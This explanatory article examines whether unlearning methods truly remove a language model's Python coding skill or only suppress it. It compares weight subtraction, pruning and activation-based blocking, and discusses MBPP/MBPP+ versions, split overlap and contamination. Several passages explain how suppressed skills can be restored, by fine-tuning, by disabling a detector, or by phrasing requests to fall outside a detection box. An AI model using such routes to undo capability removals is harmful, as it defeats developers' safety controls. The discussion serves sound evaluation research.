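# Evaluating unlearning with pass@1 on MBPP and MBPP+: is a removed coding ability gone or only suppressed?

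## What unlearning a coding skill means and what pass@1 measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or a chosen skill. Most recent work concerns large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). One reason for unlearning is that privacy law can require a company to delete a person's data after a model has learned from it. Another is that some developers would rather release a model without a dangerous or unwanted ability. Researchers have tried to remove coding ability, and they usually report success as a very low score on short Python exercises. It is harder to establish whether the ability is gone or only hidden.

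The thorough way to make a model forget is to delete the unwanted material from its training data and retrain it from scratch. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) calls this exact unlearning and notes that it is prohibitively expensive for modern language models. Practical methods are approximate. They start from the trained model and try to reach the state that retraining would have produced, at a small fraction of the cost.

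An unlearning method needs example data: a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) formally divides the original training data S into a forget set F and a retain set R, which contains everything else. It defines the ideal result as the model that training on R alone would have produced.

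That definition fits a fact or a memorised passage well. In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried to stop two code models from reproducing 300 Python examples from each of two code collections while keeping the models' general programming ability. They could check the forgetting directly by letting the model continue each example and measuring how much the continuation overlapped with the original text. Evaluators can check whether a model has forgotten a fact in a similar way, by asking the question in several wordings and seeing whether the model gives the answer.

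No collection of programs can fully represent the ability to code, because someone who can program can write a working function for a request that nobody has made before. For this reason, Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, treat skill unlearning as a separate task. Ordinary unlearning removes what a model learned from particular data, while skill unlearning aims to remove one skill, such as coding, and leave the others intact. In practice, a dataset still has to stand in for the skill. Li, Sun and Weng represent Python coding with the training problems of MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of 974 short exercises, and they concede that their approach reaches only capabilities that a dataset can capture. Xie and colleagues also start from MBPP, but they discard its reference solutions and collect 1,009 programs that the language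 model itself wrote in answer to the exercises. Both teams use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to represent what the model should keep.

The formal definition is also hard to apply to a coding skill because the training data behind the skill have no clear boundary. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MBPP, tested models trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. The training data included code only where it appeared on web pages. Pages that mixed code and text supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 percent. Given 80 attempts at each test problem, the largest model still solved about 60 percent of them. Deleting every code repository from a training corpus would therefore not be enough to define a model without the skill.

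### From one problem to a score

To build MBPP, Austin and colleagues asked crowdworkers with basic Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it, and three tests. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* prints one of the simplest, task 2. The description reads "Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists." Each test is a single line of Python with this form:

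```
assert set(similar_elements(first, second)) == set(shared)
```

The three tests differ only in the numbers that fill it:

| Test | First list | Second list | Shared elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 7, 4, 10 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 7 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 14, 13 | 17, 15, 14, 13 | 13, 14 |

An `assert` line stops the program with an error if its two sides don't match, and otherwise does nothing. Austin and colleagues put both the description and the tests into the prompt, usually after a few solved problems that show the expected format. The tests give the function's name, `similar_elements`, which the description lacks. Without that name in the prompt, a model would probably use a different one and fail all three tests, even if its logic was correct.

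Suppose the model answers with this program:

```
def similar_elements(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]
```

A script extracts the code from the answer, runs it, and then runs the tests against it. It should do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can't do damage. The dataset card recommends a safe environment, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built their own sandbox for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. On the first test, the function returns 4 and 5. The test converts the result to a set, so the order of the numbers and the kind of list don't matter, and the result matches the expected one. The other two tests also pass, so the problem counts as solved.

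Suppose the function instead returned the second and third items of the first list. It would pass the first test only because those items happen to be 4 and 5, and it would fail the other two, so it would score zero. A program that crashes, a correct function with the wrong name, and a sentence in English instead of code would also score zero.

Pass@1 does not otherwise depend on the text of the answer. The crowdworker's solution to task 2 turns both inputs into sets and takes their intersection, and the program above shares almost no wording with it. Chen and colleagues and Austin and colleagues both found that BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts, is a poor guide to whether generated code works. Overlap is the natural measure for Shan and colleagues' forgotten examples, where the text itself is the target, but measuring a skill requires running the code.

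pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. Researchers obtain the number in two ways. Under greedy decoding the model takes the most likely token at every step, which yields a single fixed answer per problem, and pass@1 is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Shan and colleagues work this way: one of their models solved 225 of the 378 problems in MBPP+, a more strictly tested version of MBPP, for a pass@1 of 59.5 percent.

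The alternative is to sample. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are, and the evaluator collects n answers to each problem. If c of them pass, the estimated chance of success in one attempt is c/n, and pass@1 is the average of that fraction over all N problems:

pass@1 = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_N/n) / N

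Chen and colleagues derive pass@1 from a more general measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of the n answers sampled for a problem are correct, their estimate of pass@k for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. When k = 1, the fraction is (n−c)/n, so the estimate is c/n.

Sampling and greedy decoding measure slightly different things. A problem that a model gets right in three samples out of ten adds 0.3 to the sampled total, but either 1 or 0 to the greedy total. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used both on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Many models scored about the same either way. CodeLlama-34B, for example, scored 51.8 percent with greedy decoding and 52.0 percent with sampling.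 But WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 73.2 percent with greedy decoding and 61.6 percent with sampling. The number of samples behind a published pass@1 also varies. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open-source models and 20 for models they reached through a paid interface.

Older headline scores need care because some are not pass@1. Austin and colleagues reported 60 percent for their largest model, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. The figure that corresponds to pass@1 is the share of individual samples that passed, which was only about 17 percent.

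### The same score as success and as failure

Most researchers who work on unlearning want coding scores to stay high, because they are removing something else and use the scores to check for unintended damage. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) addresses models that keep suggesting outdated functions from software libraries, and it treats a higher HumanEval pass@1 as a sign that general coding ability is better preserved. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) covers copyrighted and insecure code as well, and also uses HumanEval to measure what should survive. Tang and Khanna's main experiments remove non-code material, such as author biographies and the contents of books. They report MBPP pass@1 among 13 checks on general ability. The score was 0.448 for a model unlearned with an existing method and 0.442 when they added their own technique. The difference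 is far smaller than the noise, and they interpret the result as preserved ability.

Xie and colleagues aim to remove coding ability, so they treat any remaining score on MBPP as incomplete unlearning. Their method lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.693 to 0.003 on MBPP and from 0.566 to 0.000 on MBPP+, which they describe as "near-complete removal of coding ability". Li and colleagues also treat a larger drop on MBPP as better unlearning.

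In Shan and colleagues' comparison, the same zero counts heavily against a method. GradDiff, one of the methods they compared with UNBIND, pushes the model away from the forget set while training it on the retain set. On one pairing of model and code collection, GradDiff suppressed the 300 target examples marginally better than UNBIND, but the resulting model solved none of the 378 MBPP+ problems, while the UNBIND model still solved 219. Their combined score multiplies several ratios of performance after unlearning to performance before, including one for MBPP+, so a zero on MBPP+ makes the whole score zero.

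Other results distinguish these two zeros. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and the GradDiff model's perplexity on code it was supposed to keep had risen from about 3 to more than 26,000. The model had broken down, so its zero is hardly evidence that it lost coding in particular. Xie and colleagues' model still solved 65 percent of the GSM8K problems, down from 74, so its zero on MBPP+ does not come from general collapse. Its loss was selective, at least between code and school mathematics, but these scores do not show whether the coding ability is gone or only suppressed.

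### Suppression and removal

A coding ability counts as removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. It counts as suppressed if the model fails but restoring the ability takes far less effort than that. Restoring it may involve changing a prompt, deleting a line of software, or training on some number of examples for some number of steps. An unlearning method's result can fall anywhere between removal and suppression. The effort also depends on access, because a user who can only type messages to a model has fewer ways to recover a skill than someone who has a copy of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

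Two models can both score zero on MBPP for different reasons. One is a capable programmer that refuses every coding request, and the other was trained on data that contained no code. If the refusals were removed, the first model would solve most of the exercises without further training, while the second would still have to learn to program. pass@1 doesn't distinguish between them because a refusal and an ignorant guess fail the same tests.

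The first model closely resembles a real method, Key Space Detection, which is one of two from Li and colleagues. It monitors a model's internal activity, and when that activity falls within the range typical of coding requests, it stops the answer and returns "Your query is not valid." The weights don't change, so anyone who controls the software can restore the coding ability at once by switching off the check. Under the definition based on the effort needed to restore an ability, this is suppression, and it is very easy to undo, although Li and colleagues describe the result as nearly perfect unlearning.

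Real examples of the second model are harder to find. The nearest case among these sources is a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval, where it solved no problems with one sample each. Codex, which they made by training GPT models of up to that size on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 28.8 percent. If an ability had been removed, one would expect restoring it to take roughly that much training. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-3, from the same family, also scored zero on HumanEval, although the same researchers had earlier seen it write simple programs from short descriptions.

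A low pass@1 means that the model did not solve these problems under these conditions, but it may still be able to solve them under others. Tang and Khanna demonstrate this with forgotten facts. They took a model that had apparently unlearned a set of author biographies and trained it on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions. Within 32 short training steps, it had recovered 53 percent of what it had lost.

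## Find out what the method changed in the model

Before running any tests, a researcher can use the description of an unlearning method as evidence about whether a skill survives. A method can make a model fail MBPP by changing its weights, altering its activations while it runs, or intercepting its answers before they reach the user. Which of these the method does limits what the researcher can conclude from a low pass@1.

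*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which try to eliminate the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression methods, which target the model's outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey, treats suppression as the more pragmatic option because true removal is hard to scale and guarantee. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and would call everything else something different, such as suppression, obfuscation or refusal. These labels all describe a method's aim. They don't show how much effort it would take to restore the ability, and a method that aims at removal may achieve only suppression.

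In the two main attempts to unlearn Python coding, Xie and colleagues edit the model's weights, while Li, Sun and Weng leave them all unchanged.

### Subtracting a skill from the weights

Xie and colleagues' method, Reveal and Release, begins by making the model produce its own forget set, because programs from an outside source may include things the model never learned and omit things it did. They search for an instruction that draws out the model's own solutions to the MBPP exercises. The candidate instructions are soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that go into the model in place of words. A small neural network predicts which candidates are worth trying next.

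Each candidate's output receives two scores. Relevance, τ, is the pass@1 of the programs. Diversity, v, is the Vendi score, which rises as the programs become less similar in meaning. A weighted harmonic mean combines them, so a poor value on either one drags down the total:

score = 1 / (α/v + (1 − α)/τ)

Three rounds of this search produced the 1,009 programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original data. The new set is still narrow. One of the winning instructions was to "write a function that takes an integer and returns a string", and the other two were also for small programs like those in MBPP. The set has no clear examples of debugging, longer programs or other programming languages.

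The second stage uses LoRA modules. LoRA training freezes a large weight matrix W and fits a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this for unlearning in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. They trained a module on examples of an unwanted behaviour, then reversed the sign of B so that the layer outputs Wx − BAx, which pushes the model away from the behaviour. They left A unchanged because reversing both signs would have no effect, since (−B)(−A) = BA.

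Xie and colleagues repeat this operation and alternate it with repairs. A forget module, F, comes from training on the self-generated programs, and a retain module, R, comes from training on the GSM8K training problems. If Φ₀ is the original model, the model after t iterations is

Φₜ = Φ₀ − μ₀F₀ + (λ₁R₁ − μ₁F₁) + … + (λₜRₜ − μₜFₜ)

The process starts by subtracting F₀. In each iteration, the researchers train a new retain module on the damaged model and add it, then train a new forget module on the repaired model and subtract that. The numbers μ and λ set how strongly each module counts. For coding, one iteration was enough:

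final model = Φ₀ − 4F₀ + 1R₁ − 0.4F₁

Zhang and colleagues kept their weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 4 moves the model four times as far as the training run did, in the opposite direction.

Two rules guide the choice of weights. A subtraction should either cut the forget score to a tenth of its value at the start of the iteration or lower it by more than the retain score falls. An addition should bring the retain score to at least 95 percent of its value at the start of the iteration. Because that starting value is reset at each iteration, the final model can end up below 95 percent of the original's ability. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that finding the weights still took manual evaluation and trial and error.

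The finished model consists of the original weights plus a few small corrections. Whether those corrections destroy the coding skill or only steer the model away from using it depends on what the forget modules learned. Xie and colleagues argue that the model's own programs reflect how it encodes the skill, so subtracting a module trained on them is more precise. But the module may mainly make such programs more likely, since a model has little left to learn about programming from programs it can already write. Subtracting the module would then make those programs less likely and leave the underlying knowledge in place.

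The evidence for self-generated data comes from the other two tasks in the paper, removing toxic language and the ability to recognise people's names in text. Xie and colleagues adjusted the subtraction weights until modules trained on outside data and on self-generated data produced about the same amount of forgetting, then compared the side effects. In the toxicity task, perplexity on ordinary text was 10.4 with outside data and 7.8 with self-generated data from the same prompts. In the names task, the average score on the categories to be kept was 0.228 with outside data and 0.280 with self-generated data. Self-generated data had smaller side effects, but the comparison does not show whether the target ability was gone. Xie and colleagues report no matched comparison for coding.

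### What the coding scores support

Xie and colleagues compared their method with four others. DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model directly on preferences between pairs of answers, and researchers can use it for unlearning by making a refusal the preferred answer. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from Li, Pan and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), pushes the model's internal activity on forget data towards a random vector and keeps its activity on retain data close to the original. Ext-Sub, from Hu, Li and colleagues' *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), was designed to reduce falsehoods and toxic language. It compares a module trained on bad examples with one trained on ordinary instructions, treats what they share as general ability, and subtracts only the rest. PEM-external is Zhang and colleagues' single subtraction, using a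 module trained on outside data.

These are the pass@1 scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with its accuracy on GSM8K:

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.744 |
| DPO | 0.698 | 0.585 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.206 | 0.159 | 0.746 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.553 |
| PEM-external | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.652 |
| Reveal and Release | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.651 |

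DPO did not reduce coding at all. Xie and colleagues suspect that MBPP is too small to give preference training a useful signal.

They repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2:

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.526 | 0.450 | 0.376 |
| DPO | 0.516 | 0.437 | 0.377 |
| RMU | 0.415 | 0.336 | 0.345 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| PEM-external | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.337 |
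| Reveal and Release | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.441 |

Xie and colleagues' claim of near-complete removal has considerable support. Reveal and Release produced the lowest coding scores on both models, and both kept much or all of their ability in school mathematics. Xie and colleagues evaluated on the test split, so the loss should extend beyond the exercises that supplied the forget data. The result also doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of weights. When they relaxed the first rule, so that each subtraction had to remove only 60 percent of the target behaviour, the model reached a similar end point after more iterations. And because they changed the model's own weights, nobody can restore the skill by deleting a line of software.

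The evidence that the method preserved other abilities is weaker. The coding experiment tests only one of them, mathematics, using GSM8K, and the retain data also come from GSM8K's training problems. On Mistral, the GSM8K score rose from 0.376 to 0.441. Training on those problems could easily have caused the increase, while losing the ability to code is unlikely to have done so. The final score therefore combines the mathematical ability the model kept with what it gained from the retain module. PEM-external had no such training, and it kept Llama's GSM8K score within 0.002 of the original.

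A broader check would have been valuable, because subtraction can badly damage a model. In the toxicity task on Mistral, PEM-external raised perplexity on ordinary text from 5.0 to 132, while Reveal and Release raised it only to 5.7. Xie and colleagues report no perplexity for the coding task, so readers can't tell whether the model that scores zero on MBPP still writes fluent English, retains its other knowledge or follows formatting instructions.

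Reveal and Release also describes its Llama model's GSM8K score as comparable to that of the best-performing baseline. This is true if that baseline is PEM-external, the one that removed the most coding performance. On Llama, RMU cut the MBPP score to 0.206 with no loss on GSM8K, where it scored 0.746. Reveal and Release removed more coding performance than RMU but lost about nine points on GSM8K. On Mistral, it removed more coding performance than RMU and kept more of the GSM8K score.

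The largest gap is that Xie and colleagues did not report any attempt to restore coding after the last subtraction, either by training the model again or by prompting it differently. Their intermediate scores give one hint that recovery may be possible, because adding the mathematics module partly raised the MBPP score before the final subtraction lowered it again.

A separate measurement in the paper might seem to support a clean separation between coding and mathematics. To find out whether the forget and retain modules interfere, Xie and colleagues took the eight main output directions of each module in every layer, U₁ and U₂, and computed

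similarity = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖ / k, with k = 8

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average for coding was 0.0397. They give the range of the measure as 0 to 1 and conclude that the modules lie almost at right angles.

The true maximum is lower. If both modules used the same eight directions, the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂ would add up to 8, so the norm would be √8 and the similarity √8/8, or 0.354. The measured overlap is therefore about 11 percent of the maximum, not the 4 percent that the stated range implies. This is still low enough to justify adding and subtracting the modules directly. But the measure only compares the two edits with each other. It does not test whether the original weights, which remain in the sum after both edits, still hold the ability to program.

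### Deleting neurons

Instead of shifting the weights, a method can delete parts of the network. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this with Selective Pruning, which they tested mainly by removing coding ability. They recorded how active each neuron was on code and on general text, and ranked the neurons by a ratio:

score = average activity on the forget set / (average activity on the retain set + ε)

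Activity here means the absolute value of the neuron's output, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a high score is very active on code and barely active on anything else. To delete a neuron, they set its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They removed 2 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, partly because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

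Pochinkov and Schoots found that coding was partly separable from general text. In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20 percent. When they limited the loss on general text to 5 percent, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 35 percent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. These figures measure how often the model predicted the next token correctly. They did not run any programs against tests, so their results can't be converted into pass@1.

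Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that pruning is "more likely to eradicate the undesired behaviour" than other ways of controlling a model. This is plausible, since a zeroed weight holds no information, but the remaining neurons may hold enough to rebuild the skill. They suggest a test that would settle the question, counting the training steps a pruned model needs to regain its original performance, but did not run it because retraining large models is costly. They also leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual code format.

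Li, Sun and Weng used Selective Pruning as their baseline. When they used it to remove coding and retain mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01 percent of their neurons. Removing mathematics while retaining coding went well. Li and colleagues suggest that the two abilities share neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots had deleted far more neurons without reporting such a collapse, but they used other models and general text as the retain set, and neither team tested which difference mattered. Because the models pruned for coding wrote nonsense, they are a weak baseline for a claim about selective forgetting.

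### Changing the activity while the model runs

Li and colleagues' own two methods need no training and delete nothing. Both act on the feed-forward layers. Each layer expands its input into a long list of numbers, one per neuron, passes them through a simple non-linear function, and compresses the result.

The first method, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value just before the non-linear function. Li and colleagues found that these values follow different distributions when a model processes code and mathematics. They preferred adjusting neurons to deleting them because individual neurons respond to both programming keywords and numbers.

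They run the model on the MBPP and GSM8K training problems and fit a bell curve to each neuron's values on each set. The forget curve, from MBPP, has mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and the retain curve, from GSM8K, has mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r. When the model is in use and a neuron takes the value v, the method computes how likely v is under each curve, p_f and p_r. If the retain curve fits at least as well, v stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), the method replaces v with

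v_new = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f)/σ_f

This moves the value to the equivalent position on the retain curve, then reflects it about that curve's mean as an extra penalty.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the forget mean is 2, the retain mean is 0, and the neuron takes the value 1.5. The likelihood of that value is 0.352 under the forget curve and 0.130 under the retain curve, so the method changes it with a probability of 73 percent. The replacement value is 0.5, which is half a standard deviation above the retain mean, because the original value is half a standard deviation below the forget mean. Li and colleagues apply this only to the neurons whose two means differ most, and they tested it on the top 0.5, 1.5 and 3 percent.

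Unlike Neuron Adjust, which treats each neuron separately, Key Space Detection uses the values of all of a layer's neurons together, taken just after the non-linear function. Li and colleagues call these values a key vector. They collect the key vector at the last token of every MBPP training query and compute the mean and standard deviation of each component. They then define a box that extends α standard deviations on either side of the mean along every component. If the key vector falls inside the box at any step of an answer, the software stops the model and returns its fixed error message.

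For example, suppose the box has only two components. Over the MBPP queries, the first averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second averages −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With α = 15, the box runs from 0.5 to 3.5 on the first component and from −4.0 to 2.0 on the second. A query at (3.0, 0.5) is inside, so the user gets the error message. A query at (3.0, 2.5) is outside because its second component is above 2.0, and one component beyond its limit is enough for the model to answer as usual.

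Real layers have thousands of components, so even boxes this wide can separate subjects. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a box fitted to mathematics queries in the last layer of Llama-3-8B. At α = 15, the box contained nearly all the mathematics queries. Between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and no coding queries. Above 20, a few coding queries began to fall inside.

They tested both methods on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. For Key Space Detection, they report a relative drop of more than 80 percent on the forgotten skill in most tasks, with a drop of less than 10 percent on other skills and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Most of the results appear only as charts of performance relative to the original model. The exception is an experiment in which Llama-3-70B had to forget coding and mathematics at once:

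| | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 64.9% |
| With Key Space Detection | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. Neuron Adjust involves chance, so its typical performance is probably somewhat worse than the published figures. The researchers also chose α so that Key Space Detection would match or exceed the best forgetting that Neuron Adjust achieved. Key Space Detection's lead in forgetting is therefore partly due to that choice, and its small effect on the other skills at that setting is more informative.

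### What unchanged weights imply

Key Space Detection either lets the original model answer a query or blocks the answer. An MBPP problem therefore still counts as solved only if the original model can solve it and the detector missed it. The 0.5 percent in the table measures how well a box fitted to MBPP training queries catches MBPP test queries, not the model's ability to program, which the method does not change. Similarly, the 8.1 percent on GSM8K means that the detector missed about one in six of the mathematics problems that the model could solve.

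Switching off the check would bring back the full 61.1 percent on MBPP, so the model could still have the whole skill despite its near-zero pass@1, a result that Li and colleagues describe as "effectively erasing the learned skills". The same reasoning applies to Neuron Adjust, which acts deeper in the network but changes values only while the model runs and leaves the weights intact. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that methods of this kind work as external filters, because the underlying weights do not change.

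People who use a model only through a company's website can't switch off the check, but they may be able to get around it. Li and colleagues fitted the box to short MBPP exercises, so a different kind of coding request may well fall outside it, and the original model would then answer with its full ability.

UNBIND, a newer method from Shan and colleagues, has the same property, although it has a different purpose, which is to make code models forget particular programs. It detects activity related to the target code and then shifts the internal state of one layer. This cut the overlap with the target programs by 97 to 99 percent, but Shan and colleagues state that the weights remain fixed. The memorised programs are therefore still in the model, even though its users rarely see them.

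Although a model with unchanged weights must still have the skill, a change in the weights does not prove that the skill is gone. DPO changed the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the model coded as well as before. RMU also changes the weights, yet Yoon and colleagues classify methods of its type as obfuscation, because these methods scramble a model's activity on the chosen inputs without making it behave like a model that never saw the data. Reveal and Release changed the weights and brought pass@1 on MBPP+ to zero, which could mean either that the skill was removed or that the model was pushed strongly away from writing code.

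## Choose the problems: MBPP, its checked subset and MBPP+

Researchers use the name MBPP for several sets of problems, and the same model can score many points higher on one than on another. An evaluator therefore has to settle on one set before measuring forgetting, and a reader of a published result has to work out which set the researchers used.

### The versions and their splits

The full release has 974 problems. Austin and colleagues set aside 374 for training, 90 for validation, 500 for testing and 10 as worked examples for prompts. Some descriptions were vague and some functions took their inputs in unusual forms, so they edited and pruned part of the set by hand to make a smaller, checked subset. They report 426 problems in it, but the version that Hugging Face distributes as "sanitized" has 427.

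Each problem has a numeric task ID that also identifies its split. *LightMTP* (2026) lists problems 511 to 600 as validation and 601 to 974 as training, which leaves 11 to 510 for the test split.

| Split | Task IDs | Full set | Checked subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 1–10 | 10 | 7 |
| Test | 11–510 | 500 | 257 |
| Validation | 511–600 | 90 | 43 |
| Training | 601–974 | 374 | 120 |
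| Total | | 974 | 427 |

The editing made the problems easier. Austin and colleagues compared 100 problems in their original and edited forms, and the editing had changed the description, the tests or both in 71 of them. Their largest model's pass@1 was 20.8 percent on the original versions and 31.9 percent on the edited ones. A model's score on the full set is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the checked subset.

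MBPP+ builds on the checked subset. The maintainers of EvalPlus, the testing framework that Liu and colleagues introduced, reviewed the checked problems again and kept 399, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*. In April 2024 they removed another 21 because the original MBPP tests for them were wrong, which left 378. They also improved the reference solutions and advised users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points on both the base and extended tests.

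Much of that rise comes from the smaller denominator. If no model can pass the 21 broken problems, removing them multiplies every score by 399/378, or 1.056. A model that scored 0.700 would then score 0.739, but an unlearned model that scored 0.010 would only reach 0.011. Mixing the two versions distorts the retention ratio, which is the score after unlearning divided by the score before it. If the "before" score came from the set of 378 and the "after" score from the set of 399, a method that did nothing would appear to have removed 5 percent of the model's coding performance.

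The number 378 does not fully identify the version either. EvalPlus corrected the reference solutions to three problems in June 2024, and its October 2024 release changed some of the checks again.

Labels in papers can also mislead readers about which problems or tests were used. *NExT* (2024) moves half of the test problems into the training set, so its MBPP test set has 250 problems. *CASTILLO* (2025) applies the word "sanitized" to all 974. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) labels its scores MBPP+ but uses only the base tests, on the older set of 399 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) starts from the 378 and excludes 57 because their tests appear faulty.

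### Work out which problems a published score used

With one attempt per problem, pass@1 can take only certain values, so a reader can often tell how many problems a score is based on.

Both Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues say they evaluated on the test split, which has 500 problems in the full release. But Xie and colleagues report an MBPP score of 0.693 for the original Llama model, which is impossible with 500 problems, because 346 correct answers give 0.692 and 347 give 0.694. With 378 problems, 262 correct answers give 0.693. All 24 MBPP and MBPP+ scores in their comparisons on Llama and Mistral fit a total of 378, as do the scores Li and colleagues report for Llama-3-70B. One of those scores, 61.1 percent, is 231 out of 378 and is also impossible with 500.

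Both teams therefore probably used the 378 problems of MBPP+ for both columns. Their MBPP column would be the score on the base tests, and their MBPP+ column the score on all the tests. The EvalPlus software prints both scores after a run. This inference assumes one answer per problem, since an average over several samples could take other values. If it is right, the two columns are easy to compare because they differ only in the tests. But both would include problems from the training split, so neither would be a pure test-split score.

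### The overlap between the forget set and MBPP+

The training split matters because Li and colleagues took their forget data from it, and Xie and colleagues probably did too. It has 374 exercises, the same as the number of reference solutions Xie and colleagues mention. Three rounds of answers to those exercises would make 1,122 programs, and removing duplicates could plausibly leave their 1,009.

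The checked subset has 427 problems, 120 of them from MBPP's training split. EvalPlus removed 49 of the 427 to make MBPP+, which has 378. MBPP+ therefore contains between 71 and 120 training problems, or 19 to 32 percent of its total, depending on how many of the removed problems came from the training split. If the removals fell evenly across the splits, it would contain about 106, or 28 percent.

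The task IDs give the exact number, and anyone who has installed EvalPlus can count them:

```
from evalplus.data import get_mbpp_plus

ids = [int(t.split("/")[1]) for t in get_mbpp_plus()]
print(sum(i >= 601 for i in ids), "of", len(ids))
```

The overlap can distort a middling score, because a method may suppress the exercises it was fitted to more strongly than it suppresses coding in general. Suppose that 106 of the 378 problems are training problems, and that the original model solves 214 problems, spread evenly between the training problems and the rest. Two imaginary methods could then produce the same overall score in very different ways:

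| | Training problems solved | Other problems solved | Overall pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 of 106 | 154 of 272 | 0.566 |
| Method A | 0 of 106 | 154 of 272 | 0.407 |
| Method B | 43 of 106 | 111 of 272 | 0.407 |

Method A has blocked a list of exercises without reducing the underlying skill, whereas Method B has weakened coding in general. One of Xie and colleagues' results could reflect either effect. The unlearning method RMU lowered Mistral's MBPP+ score from 0.450 to 0.336, a loss of 43 problems. If RMU's forget data came from the training split, problems from that split could account for the entire loss.

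The overlap cannot explain a score near zero. Before unlearning, Xie and colleagues' Llama model solved 214 of the MBPP+ problems. At most 120 of those were training problems, so it must have solved at least 94 others, and after Reveal and Release it solved none of them. Key Space Detection, Li and colleagues' method of blocking coding requests, cut the number of problems Llama-3-70B solved from 193 to 2, so it also stopped the model from solving many exercises outside the forget set. Both methods therefore affected problems they were not fitted to, although these were still short MBPP exercises.

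An evaluator can deal with the overlap by reporting the problems numbered 601 and above separately from the rest. Restricting the main result to the test split would be stricter and would leave between 208 and 257 of the 378 problems. The final score should also exclude problems used to choose a method's settings, which is what the validation split is for, and problems used as worked examples in the prompt. *LightMTP* uses tasks 2 to 4 as worked examples, which is harmless on its own validation problems, but MBPP+ may include up to seven of MBPP's prompt examples.

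### Contamination from pretraining

A model may have seen MBPP problems or their solutions before unlearning, which researchers call contamination. Crowdworkers were allowed to consult the internet while writing MBPP, so some solutions probably existed online before the dataset did. If a model passes a problem by recalling its solution, unlearning can lower the score by disrupting that memory without affecting the model's ability to write new programs.

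Estimates of contamination vary widely because researchers counted different things. Austin and colleagues looked for exact lines of the reference solutions in their pretraining data, ignoring lines that appeared more than twice in MBPP. *CodeRL* (2022) applies nearly the same check to the training set of APPS, a collection of programming problems.

Line matching misses a copy whose variables have been renamed. To catch such copies, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched the code in two public collections, the Pile and StarCoderData, using two comparisons. They measured how many characters would have to change to turn one program into the other, and they compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent structure without regard to names. They counted a problem as seen if either comparison found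 a perfect match.

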